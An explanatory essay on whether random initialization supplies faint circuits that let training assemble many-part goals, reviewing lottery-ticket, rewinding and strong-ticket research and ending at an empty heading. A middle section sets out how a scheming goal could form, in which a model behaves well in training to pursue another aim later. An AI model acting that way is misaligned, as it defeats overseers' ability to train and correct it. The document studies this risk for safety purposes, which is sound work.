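# Circuits present at initialization and whether they make many-part goals easy to learn

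## What is a coordination barrier, and how could a random starting network remove it?

A coordination barrier is the difficulty of learning, through many small improvements, a mechanism whose parts are useful only together. It arises in artificial neural networks because training changes a network in tiny steps and favours those that immediately improve its performance. If two parts of a mechanism each do nothing without the other, a first step towards either one brings no improvement, so it is hard to see how training could produce both. Trained networks nevertheless contain such mechanisms. One proposed explanation is that a large network starts with so many random settings that faint versions of every part may already be present, in which case training only has to strengthen them.

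The question matters for AI safety because some of the goals researchers least want a model to acquire appear to need several parts at once. The main example is a goal that leads a model to behave well in training only so it can pursue something else later. A high coordination barrier should make such goals rare, but researchers would lose that reassurance if a random starting network removed the barrier.

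### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it computes. Large language models have many billions of weights. An input, such as an image or text encoded as numbers, passes through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum.

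Initialization gives the weights random values before training starts, so the network at first produces noise. To improve it, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the word that comes next. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates that direction from small batches of data.

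This procedure is strictly local. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on how training could produce a deceptive model, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a gradient reflects only the gains from tiny changes to the current model, not the benefits of redesigning it from the ground up.

Developers also don't choose the resulting mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A trained model may therefore pursue an unintended goal, as long as that goal produced good scores on the training examples.

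Researchers who look inside networks often describe what they find as circuits, which are sets of connected weights and neurons that together carry out one computation. A standard example in Barez and colleagues is the induction head circuit, found in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This circuit continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the circuit predicts "B". It uses two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The second finds a position whose record matches the current word and copies the word there. The circuit needs both heads, because the second has nothing to match without the records, and the records don't affect this prediction until the second head matches them.

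### Two parts that need each other

The smallest version of the problem has two parts, with strengths a and b. The network's output is the product ab, the correct output is s, and a natural loss is ½(s − ab)². If s = 1 and both parts are absent (a = b = 0), the loss is ½. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is still ½, so adding the first part alone doesn't reduce the loss. With a = b = 1, the loss is zero.

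If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the two strengths change over time as follows:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Saxe and colleagues derived these equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) to describe how two successive layers of weights learn in a linear network, one that omits the nonlinear rule. Both equations share the factor s − ab, which is the remaining error. The difficulty comes from the other factor, which makes each part's growth rate proportional to the other part's value. When a and b are both zero, both rates are zero, so training never changes either part.

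A circuit faces a coordination barrier when the gradient on each part depends on the strength of the other parts and is zero when they are absent. The barrier gets worse with more parts. If the output is a product of three strengths, the gradient on each is proportional to the product of the other two, so a network that has one part in full and lacks the other two gets zero gradient on both missing parts.

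But the parts are stuck only when both are exactly zero. That point is a saddle point, where the loss is flat in the immediate neighbourhood but falls when a and b change together in certain ways, and Saxe and colleagues note that it is unstable. If training starts at a = b = 0.01 instead, the loss is only 0.0001 lower, too little to notice on a training curve, but each part now grows at a rate of about 0.01 and speeds up the other as it grows. Even one nonzero part is enough. With a = 0.01 and b = 0, the gradient on b is 0.01, and once b is above zero, a begins to grow too. If the parts start with opposite signs, say a = 0.02 and b = −0.01, their sum grows while their difference shrinks, so b crosses zero and becomes positive. Only a start with a exactly equal to −b leads back to the saddle, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of producing one.

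In this example, a random start removes the barrier without containing a working circuit. The starting values only have to be nonzero, which is a very modest requirement. The example makes this requirement look easier to meet than it is, because there is only one task and nothing else in the network could do it.

Real networks can also start nearer to the saddle or further from it. In very wide linear networks, this depends on the size of the random weights, as Jacot, Ged and colleagues showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021). If the variance of the weights shrinks more slowly than one over the width, the network starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle. If it shrinks faster, the network starts close to a saddle and far from any perfect solution. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear rule, behave similarly when they start with small weights.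 *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that gradient descent stays stuck near the origin for a number of steps until it finds an escape direction, and then the loss drops suddenly. The barrier therefore tends to appear as a delay. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the delay is short in two-layer linear networks, because it grows only logarithmically as the initial weights get smaller.

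Induction heads show a comparable pattern in language models. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which Olsson and colleagues followed models through training. Early on, the models did not benefit from repeated sequences. Then, within a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the circuit formed and the models began to benefit. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that the first head's contribution was built in. Models with several layers then acquired the ability earlier, and so did one-layer models, which otherwise never acquire it. A coordination barrier would explain this result, but the test is not clean, because the change also lets a single layer do a job that normally takes two.

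A faint version of a part can also arise without a lucky draw. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that reads N pairs of items and labels and must then give the label of one of the items. The paper reduces the transformer's induction circuit to three strengths, all of which start at zero. The first governs how strongly each label attends to the item before it, the second how strongly the final query attends to the label paired with the matching item, and the third how strongly the network outputs what it has retrieved. If this circuit behaved like the two-number example, all three strengths would stay at zero.

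Training does find the circuit, because an untrained attention head returns the average of everything it can attend to. That average contains the right label, diluted by all the others, which is enough to give the output strength a gradient. Once the output works, the matching step has a gradient too, since the average that each label receives includes a trace of its own item. The link from label to item comes last. Muşat and colleagues proved that the three always emerge in this order, and that the time this takes grows with the square of N. The trace of the right label that started the process came from the design of attention, not from random weights, so getting past a coordination barrier is not by itself evidence that a network's initialization held a weak copy of the circuit.

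### The parts of a deceptive goal

A deceptive goal is a goal other than the intended one, held by a model that behaves well in training because doing so serves that goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and colleagues warn that networks could learn to plan towards internally represented goals that are broad in scope and misaligned, and that deception could make this misalignment hard to correct in training. Accounts of this kind usually require four things of the model. It needs a long-term aim, one that extends past the episode, which is the stretch of activity that training scores. It needs situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is in training and roughly what training rewards. It needs to be able to plan. Finally, its aim, knowledge and planning must be linked, so that the aim directs the planning, the planning draws on the knowledge, and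 the model concludes that behaving well now will protect its aim later.

Two of these, a longer time horizon and knowledge of being in training, can take the places of a and b. A model that does not know it is in training gains no reward from a slightly longer time horizon, and it loses some whenever it gives up a present gain for a future one. Knowing that it is in training does not make a model deceptive if it cares about nothing beyond the episode. This is only an analogy, because how far ahead a goal reaches is not obviously a single number that multiplies another, but it shows why a gradient might not point towards either.

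In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith discusses the researcher Evan Hubinger's example of training that turns a model that cares about collecting gold coins within the episode into one that cares about gold coins over all time. In English, this change amounts to deleting a phrase, but gradient descent would need a continuous path between the two models along which every small step raises the reward. A somewhat longer horizon may bring no benefit if the model still expects training to modify it within that time. The model may also lack the machinery for the extra reasoning, which training would have to build. Elsewhere in his report, Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and says that no tiny adjustment to the strengths of his synapses would make him devoted to the distant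 future.

He does not think the objection is decisive, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with billions of dimensions. As an example, he gives the mistaken belief that eyes could not have evolved.

The eye also shows how a coordination barrier can be lower than it looks, because a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful before there is any lens. Similarly, planning helps a model with ordinary tasks, and some knowledge of its own situation may help too, so training could produce both without any deception. A long-term aim might also arise for unrelated reasons; Carlsmith suggests that goals may not come with time limits unless something in training imposes them. If the parts form separately in this way and combine later, the barrier hardly matters. The barrier is mainly a problem for the account in which training creates a long-term aim because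 of the deception it will lead to, and the contents of the starting network matter most for that account.

### Selection and construction

Training can be pictured broadly as either construction or selection. In the construction picture, training builds a model step by step, and the starting weights are little more than a reasonable place to begin. In the selection picture, initialization provides a set of candidate models, and training increases the influence of some and reduces that of the rest. Interest in selection grew out of research on "winning tickets", parts of a network that train well by themselves from their original starting weights.

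John Wentworth distinguished selecting a model from constructing one in a comment on Alex Flint's 2021 post *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. He wrote that the lottery ticket idea has many possible versions, which differ over what the candidates are, but that in all of them training selects a model rather than constructing one. He considered this the property that mainly matters for inner alignment, the problem of getting a model's own goal to match the one that training is meant to instil. His extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that starts with every possible computer program, including deceptive ones, and gives more weight to those that predict the data. Wentworth contrasted this with biological evolution, which took a long time to build anything that behaves much like an agent. Abram Demski has similarly argued that some versions of the lottery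 ticket idea seem to put deceptive circuits in the network before training begins.

If training only selected circuits that were already complete at initialization, there would be no coordination barrier, because no parts would need to be assembled. The proposal about faint parts is weaker, since it has training both select and build. In the two-number example, the solutions have a and b either both positive or both negative. The sum of a and b never changes sign during training, so the random start determines which kind of solution the network reaches, and in that sense training selects. But from a start of 0.01, each part has to grow a hundredfold, and training supplies all of that growth. How much the barrier should reassure a safety researcher depends on how much selection and building each contribute in large networks, and on whether a faint version of a part actually helps training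 or is merely nonzero.

### The argument for easy many-part goals

The reasoning that would make coordination barriers harmless, and deceptive goals correspondingly more likely, runs as follows:

1. A large random network contains weak versions of the parts that a many-part goal needs.
2. Gradient descent strengthens whatever is useful, including parts that are still weak.
3. It does so soon enough, and before rival circuits remove the incentive.
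4. So many-part goals are easy for training to reach.

A rival that does the same job without a partner can keep a two-part circuit from forming, even when both parts are useful, present at the start, and strengthened by gradient descent. Suppose the output is ab + c, where c is the strength of the rival, and a and b start at 0.01 while c starts at zero. The rival grows at nearly full speed from the first step because its gradient is the remaining error. By the time it has eliminated the error, a and b have reached only about 0.027, and they stop growing because there is no error left to reduce.

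Premise 1, about what a random network contains, depends on whether a large random network contains every small one. It also depends on what it means for a circuit to be present before training, because a thorough enough search may create a circuit rather than find it. The lottery ticket experiments are the usual evidence for this premise. Premise 2 raises the questions of whether training only chooses among small adjustments of the starting network or can move further from it, and whether learning can begin without some trace of the target already there. Premise 3 depends partly on how long it takes to amplify a circuit with many weak parts, which can be calculated, and partly on what determines which starting circuits come to dominate in real training runs, which has to be observed.

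Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not readily follow for deceptive goals in particular. It is easy to imagine a weak attention pattern in a random network, but much less clear what a weak version of a long-term aim would be, or whether one could exist before the network has learned about the world. This last doubt applies less to a model that has already learned to predict human text, and developers usually start from such a model when they train for goals.

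## What did the lottery ticket experiments find?

The lottery ticket experiments grew out of pruning, the practice of deleting weights from a trained network to make it smaller. Developers can often delete more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy, but a network that starts training with so few weights usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate. However, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that a heavily pruned network could learn as well as the full one if each remaining weight was reset to the exact random value it had before training. This suggested that the random network had contained a small part that was well suited to learning the task.

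### Iterative magnitude pruning

The procedure that Frankle and Carbin used, iterative magnitude pruning, works as follows:

1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, typically a fifth of those that remain, by fixing them at zero.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its value in the copy, then return to step 2.

A mask records which weights survive, and together with the copied values it defines a subnetwork of the original random network. Deleting a fifth of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of them after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen, so finding a subnetwork that small takes fifteen training runs.

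Frankle and Carbin applied this to Lenet, a small network with 266,000 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They found winning tickets of several sizes. The subnetwork with 21.1% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. The one with 13.5% was the most accurate on new images, beating the full network by more than 0.3 percentage points. The one with 3.6%, fewer than 10,000 weights, still performed about as well as the full network.

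Frankle and Carbin tested whether these results depended on the starting values or only on the pattern of connections. They kept each mask but redrew the surviving weights from the same random distribution. The redrawn subnetworks became less accurate than the full network once only 21.1% of the weights remained, while the tickets did not until only 2.9% remained. With about 21% of the weights remaining, the ticket learned 2.51 times as fast as its redrawn version and was half a percentage point more accurate.

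Subnetworks with redrawn starting weights learned more slowly and were less accurate on new images. But as long as at least 5% of the weights remained, every subnetwork, redrawn or not, eventually reached 100% accuracy on the training images. A high coordination barrier would have stopped the redrawn subnetworks from learning.

Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they did not start unusually close to their trained values. Even where tickets work best, then, training builds much of the final subnetwork. They suggested that the starting values might help by placing the subnetwork in a region where gradient descent works particularly well.

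### Existence and use

The lottery ticket hypothesis is only that such subnetworks exist. The full network has starting weights θ₀, and a mask m is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The hypothesis is that for some m with few ones, the subnetwork that starts from m × θ₀ (each weight multiplied by its mask entry) reaches its lowest held-out loss in no more steps than the full network, and with at least the same accuracy.

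The stronger lottery ticket conjecture is that ordinary training of the full network works by finding and strengthening a well-initialized subnetwork. If so, larger networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin presented the conjecture as untested, writing that they "do not empirically show" it.

Iterative magnitude pruning cannot test the conjecture, because it trains the ticket alone. Deleting the other weights changes the gradient on those that remain, so a subnetwork that learns well by itself may do very little inside the full network. In the earlier example with output ab + c, a and b barely grow because c removes the error first. If a mask deletes c, a and b grow until their product removes the error.

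Real tickets are a less extreme case, since the mask keeps the weights that training made large in the full network, which presumably used them. But the mask is chosen at the end of training, so the weights it keeps may have been promising from the start, or they may just be where training happened to build something.

### Larger networks need a later starting point

Frankle and Carbin already had trouble finding winning tickets in two deeper networks, VGG-19 and Resnet-18, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found none at the standard learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. They had to use warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero, and for Resnet-18 they also had to lower the rate. In a competing result, Liu and colleagues had found that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights, start from new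 random values and still match the full network. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the original values mattered when they pruned much further.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values at step k, shortly after training began, instead of to their random starting values. This change to the procedure, known as rewinding, made it work on much larger networks. The paper also introduced a test that helps to explain why.

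The test makes two copies of a network at step k and trains both to the end on the same data in different random orders. It then averages the weights of the two trained networks in various proportions and measures the error of each blended network. If that error stays within two percentage points of the average error of the two trained networks, the copies are linearly mode connected, and Frankle and colleagues call the network stable at step k. If the error rises sharply in between, the copies have reached different solutions, so the starting weights and the first k steps had not determined where training would end up.

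Lenet was stable at step zero. With standard training settings, none of the larger networks was, and the error of their blends rose to the level of random guessing. But every network became stable fairly early in training, and its pruned subnetwork did so at least as early:

| Network | Training images | Share of training before the full network is stable | Share before the pruned subnetwork is stable |
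|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | MNIST | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |

At these levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network only when they started from a point at which they were stable. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a pruned ResNet-50 reset to its random starting weights scored 73.7%, 2.4 points below the full network. This was only slightly above the scores of a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size (73.1%) and one with the same mask and redrawn weights (73.4%). When Frankle and colleagues rewound the weights to the fifth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the subnetwork matched the full network. They called it "matching" rather than a winning ticket because its weights were no longer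 random.

Stability also depended on the training settings. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were unstable at step zero with the standard learning rate, but with a lower rate or with warmup, their pruned subnetworks were stable at step zero and matched the full network. The random weights came from the same distribution in both cases. Whether a random network contains a ticket that pruning can find therefore depends partly on how the network will be trained, so it is hard to describe a ticket as a property of the starting weights alone.

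Good subnetworks may exist at or near initialization even where magnitude pruning misses them. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a different search method that finds tickets near initialization that are about as accurate as rewound ones, or better. But magnitude pruning picks out the weights that the full network relied on after training, so its failure at step zero is more informative about what ordinary training does. In large networks, the weights that training ended up using had no visible advantage at the start.

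### What a ticket carries

Stability matters because a ticket appears to succeed by returning to a solution that the full network found. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared tickets with the pruned, fully trained networks their masks came from. As a control, they trained networks with the same masks from fresh random weights. On MNIST, with 95% of the weights deleted, tickets started at a distance of 13.61 from the pruned network's trained weights, compared with 17.46 for the controls, so the tickets started only about a fifth closer.

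A ticket's starting point was enough to determine the outcome of training. After training, the tickets were more than three times as close to the pruned network as the control networks were. Blending a control network with the pruned network raised the error, but blending a ticket with it did not. The tickets' predictions differed from the pruned network's on 0.9% of test images, compared with 2.8% for the controls. With a rewound ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they differed on 9.4% of images for the tickets and 20.3% for the controls.

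Evci and colleagues also found that tickets did not start with larger gradients than other sparse networks, so they were not easier to train in any general sense. The mask was fitted to one solution, and training could reach that solution from the starting values. On this account, a ticket rewound to step zero fails in large networks because the random weights do not yet lead to any one solution, and a mask made for one solution is of little use for reaching another. According to later papers, *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also concluded that the mask carries information about the region where training ends.

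In small networks, much of what the starting values contribute comes from their signs. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, redrew the starting values of tickets, shuffled them within a layer, or set all the surviving weights in a layer to the same size. Each change damaged learning when the new signs were random, but the tickets trained well when each weight kept its original sign. Since this held even when the weights in a layer differed only in sign, these tickets needed roughly one bit per weight from initialization.

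The same experiments showed that applying a mask partly trains the network. Zhou and colleagues found that the deleted weights had mostly been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero completed that change. Freezing them at their random starting values instead gave worse results. This helps explain why some masked networks perform far better than chance before their weights are trained.

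In a large network, the starting signs carry almost no information about the trained ones. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, followed the signs of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet as three methods pruned it to 10% of its weights during training. About half the signs at the end differed from those at the start, which is what chance would produce. Most of the changes happened in the first ten epochs. Gadhikar and colleagues then took the final mask and trained it again from various starting values. For one of the methods, called AC/DC, the results were:

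| Starting values given to the final mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entirely random | 70.6% |
| Sizes from epoch 10, random signs | 70.93% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97% |
| Signs from epoch 30, random sizes | 74.89% |
| Original pruned network, for comparison | 74.68% |

Ten epochs of training had therefore supplied most of what the mask lacked, almost entirely through the weights' signs. A second method gave a similar result, while the third needed the signs from epoch 30 to match its original accuracy. None of the three is iterative magnitude pruning, so the comparison with tickets is indirect, but the results point to the same early period of training as rewinding does. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) also reports that the signs of most surviving weights settle by the end of warmup. Later sign corrections occur mainly in phases when the full network is training, which suggests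 that the extra weights help the surviving ones change sign.

### Moving a mask to another random start

Later work found that some of the damage Frankle and Carbin saw when they redrew the weights came from a mismatch between the mask and the new weights, rather than from losing an unusually lucky draw, as was natural to assume. The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so if two of them swap places and take their connections with them, the network still computes the same function. Two networks that start from different random weights may therefore learn much the same thing but give the roles to different neurons, and a mask made for one will then delete the wrong connections in the other.

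In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained two networks from different random starts and matched the neurons in one to those in the other. They then rearranged the first network's mask to fit the second. With the rearranged mask in place from initialization, the second network trained to the same accuracy as a full network.

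*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on more networks and found a smaller benefit. For a ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights deleted, the original ticket scored 91.15% on CIFAR-10. The mask scored 88.68% on a new random start and 89.38% when it was rearranged to match the new network's neurons, so matching closed a little over a quarter of the gap. Matching worked better in wider networks, where the neurons of the two networks are easier to pair up. A large gap remained on ImageNet, and Adnan and colleagues thought imperfect matching might be the cause. In their ResNet-20 experiments, neither the original tickets nor the rearranged masks did well from step zero, and both improved with rewinding.

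The original random start was therefore less special than it had seemed. Another can use much of the same mask if the right neurons take the right roles. But researchers first have to train both full networks to find out which neurons those are. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the neurons at initialization did not bring the trained networks any closer together. The random weights may slightly favor particular roles in ways the matching method cannot detect, or the roles may be settled only after training starts. In networks that are unstable at step zero, the roles must be settled at least partly after training starts, since two copies with identical starting weights reach different solutions.

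### A network whose features can be read

Nobody can list all the features that an ordinary network computes, so it is hard to say what a mask preserves. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies a network so simple that all its features can be listed. The network had 16 or 32 hidden neurons in most experiments, and it learned logical rules of the form "A and B and C and D, or E and F and G and H", where each group of four inputs is a clause.

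The trained network recognises clauses through patterns of signs. A neuron that is evidence for "true" responds positively to all four inputs of a clause, while one that is evidence for "false" responds positively to one input and negatively to the other three. Bebchuk and Shavit could therefore measure how far the random start was from the final pattern for every neuron and clause. They called a start a near-code if at most one of its four signs was wrong.

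This lets us study ordinary training of the full network, which the pruning experiments leave out. With 32 neurons, 59% of the places where a finished pattern formed had started as near-codes, compared with 39% of all places, so training favoured places that were already close. But the other 41% of finished patterns formed in places that were not close, and many near-codes never became finished patterns, especially on neurons crowded with other patterns.

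Bebchuk and Shavit then trained pruned versions with half the weights. A random mask and a mask taken from the trained network produced the same overall share of near-codes at initialization, about 37%. The difference was in where the near-codes were:

| Network | Finished patterns that began as near-codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 54.6% | 73.6% |
| Ticket reset to initialization | 69.3% | 76.7% |
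| Ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| Full network | 59.4% | 77.1% |

Some of this advantage comes from the mask itself. A neuron's response to each input is a sum over many weights, so deleting some of them changes all its patterns at once and can turn a poor start into a near-code. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore reject the idea that a ticket is "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights".

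Retraining also doesn't restore the same circuit neuron by neuron. The ticket reset to initialization recovered 53% of the full network's patterns on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask. Recovery was consistently higher when Bebchuk and Shavit also counted patterns that had moved to a different neuron. A family of features survives, but different neurons can carry them. The ticket's mask lost part of its advantage when they paired it with fresh random weights, so it was useful mainly in combination with its original initial weights. They are cautious about how far this extends to larger networks, and compare it to a cancer cure that works in mice.

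### Step zero and the first phase of training

For LeNet on MNIST, the random initial weights already determine roughly which solution training will reach, and a small subset of them can reach it when trained alone. But the initial weights provide something closer to a set of tendencies than to a weak working circuit, because most of their effect comes from their signs and they still have to change a lot during training.

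For networks trained on ImageNet, these experiments indicate that almost none of the trained circuit is present at initialization. Much of it forms in the first few per cent of training, after which a pruned subnetwork can finish training on its own. Faint traces of the circuit may still be present at initialization but missed by pruning, as the near-codes in the toy network probably would be if nobody knew what to look for. However, all the large networks in these experiments were image classifiers, and none of the experiments isolated a circuit whose parts are useless on their own.

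That last gap matters most for coordination barriers. If a large network must get past such a barrier early in training, it may do so before the point to which researchers rewind its weights. A rewound ticket would then start with the difficult part already done, and researchers could not tell from its success whether the missing parts came from the random weights or from the first steps of training.

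## Does a large random network contain every small network?

Researchers who prune networks normally train every subnetwork they test, so it is hard to tell how much the random weights could do alone. A more direct test is to freeze all the weights at their random values and search only for a good mask. A subnetwork that performs well without any weight training is called a strong ticket. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough random network almost certainly contains close copies of every network below a certain size. This does not by itself show that random networks hold weak versions of useful circuits, because each copy appears only under the right mask, and nearly all the information about the copied network is in the mask.

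### How researchers found untrained subnetworks

Zhou and colleagues came across strong tickets while studying ordinary ones. They took masks from trained networks and applied them to the original random weights. Each mask was a list of zeros and ones showing which weights to keep, and nothing else was transferred from the trained network. Without a mask, a random network recognises about 10% of MNIST digits, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to nearly 40% with a mask that kept the weights that were largest after training, and to about 80% with one that kept only large weights whose sign had not changed.

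They then trained masks directly. Each weight stays frozen but has a trainable probability of staying in the network. At every step the program draws a mask from these probabilities, and gradient descent adjusts them to lower the loss. Learned masks reached 95.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Scaling up the surviving weights, to make up for the deleted ones, brought accuracy close to that of ordinary training (Conv4 and Conv6 are small image networks):

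| Network | Best mask copied from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask with scaling | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Conv6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Drawing a new mask at every step makes the gradient noisy, because in a large network the program will almost never see the same subnetwork twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed this randomness with an algorithm called edge-popup:

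1. Give every weight a random value and freeze it. Give it a score as well.
2. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores (the top 30%, for example) and set the others to zero. Run a batch of training examples through this subnetwork.
3. For every weight, including the deleted ones, estimate whether using it would lower the loss. The estimate multiplies the weight by the output of the neuron it comes from and by the gradient at the neuron it leads to.
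4. Raise or lower each score accordingly and return to step 2.

A deleted weight whose score keeps rising eventually "pops up" into the subnetwork again. The estimate in step 3 is approximate because a weight is either in or out of the subnetwork, so the loss has no true gradient with respect to that choice. The algorithm updates the scores as if the choice were smooth.

On ImageNet, edge-popup found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that reached 73.3% accuracy with 20.6 million untrained weights. A trained ResNet-34, which is about the same size, has the same accuracy. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

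The random weights that worked best here were the least varied. In the network that scored 73.3%, all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. When the sizes also varied, following a normal distribution, the score fell to 67.95%. The number of possible masks seemed to matter more than the variety of weights. Subnetworks did best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose when they widened the random network but kept the subnetwork the same size, which left more masks to choose from.

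### Copying one weight with several random ones

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that every large enough random network contains an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network of the same size. Any one mask is very unlikely to produce a good copy, but each additional weight doubles the number of masks, so some mask should work once the network is large enough. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) turned this intuition into a theorem in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

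The theorem applies to any target network with l layers and up to d neurons per layer, provided that its weights and inputs stay within fixed bounds. If a random network with 2l layers is wide enough, then with high probability some mask brings its output within ε of the target's output on every allowed input. Malach and colleagues needed a width polynomial in d, l and 1/ε, which Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) estimated at about d⁵l²/ε² in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*. For a modest target with three layers of 100 neurons and an error of 0.01, that formula gives about 900 trillion neurons per layer, so the theorem had little bearing on real networks.

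The proof approximates the target network one weight at a time. Suppose a connection in the target has weight 0.37. The random network probably has no connection with that weight, but it has many parallel routes between the same two points, each through a different neuron in an extra layer. These extra layers are why the random network needs twice the depth. Each route multiplies the signal by the product of its two random weights, and the contributions of all the routes add up. (ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the proof uses separate routes for positive and negative inputs.) Malach and colleagues keep the route whose product is closest to 0.37 and delete the others. Getting within ε of the target weight this way requires a number of routes proportional to 1/ε.

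Pensia and colleagues keep several routes and add their numbers together. Suppose there are ten routes, with numbers drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. The chance that at least one number lies within 0.01 of 0.37 is about 10%. But ten numbers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, each with its own sum. For instance, if the numbers included 0.83, −0.57 and 0.11, keeping those three would give exactly 0.37. On average, there are about 300 sums per unit of length near 0.37, so about six lie within 0.01 of it. With 20 numbers, there are over a million subsets, and on average about 4,500 of their sums are that close.

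An average of six does not guarantee success, because there is a one in 1,024 chance that all ten numbers are negative, in which case no subset comes near 0.37. Pensia and colleagues therefore rely on a 1998 theorem by George Lueker, which shows that a number of random values proportional to log(1/ε) is enough, with high probability, for subset sums to come within ε of every target between −0.5 and 0.5. Improving the precision from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 100 times as many routes if only one can be kept, but only about twice as many if several can be added together.

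The required width falls accordingly, to about d × log(dl/ε), still with 2l layers. For the target with three layers of 100 neurons, this is about 1,000 neurons per layer instead of 900 trillion, though both figures leave out constant factors. With high probability, a single random network also contains a close copy of every network of the given size, so if it contains a good digit classifier, it also contains one that gets nearly every digit wrong.

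### Attention and finite precision

These proofs cover networks that only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple nonlinear rule. Attention heads also compare positions in a text. A head computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key, with a separate matrix of weights for each, and multiplies them together to decide how strongly one position should attend to another. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved that random attention contains strong tickets as well. Only the product of the query and key matrices affects the comparison, so a random head already has the two successive sets of weights that the subset-sum argument needs, and the network needs no extra attention layers. For H heads with inputs of dimension d, it is enough for the keys and values inside each head to have a dimension of about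 d × log(Hd^1.5). (The values are the content that a head copies.)

Otsuka and colleagues extended the theorem to whole transformers without normalization layers, which rescale the signals in most practical language models. A large enough random transformer of this type therefore contains, under some mask, a copy of any small one, including one with a working induction head circuit. In experiments with small targets, the copying error shrank exponentially as the heads became wider. Their proof uses larger starting values for the query and key weights than is usual. When they ran edge-popup on three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, scaling these weights up by the corresponding factor of about 2.8 brought the masked models' loss closer to that of trained models.

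Computers store weights with limited precision, so the possible values lie on a grid. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, proved one theorem for networks with and without such a grid. If neighbouring values are δ apart, a random network with 2l layers and a width of about d × log(1/δ) is enough. As the grid gets finer, their result becomes the one by Pensia and colleagues. If the target's weights lie on the same grid, the random network can contain an exact copy, and the probability that it does not falls exponentially as the network gets wider.

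### What the mask contributes

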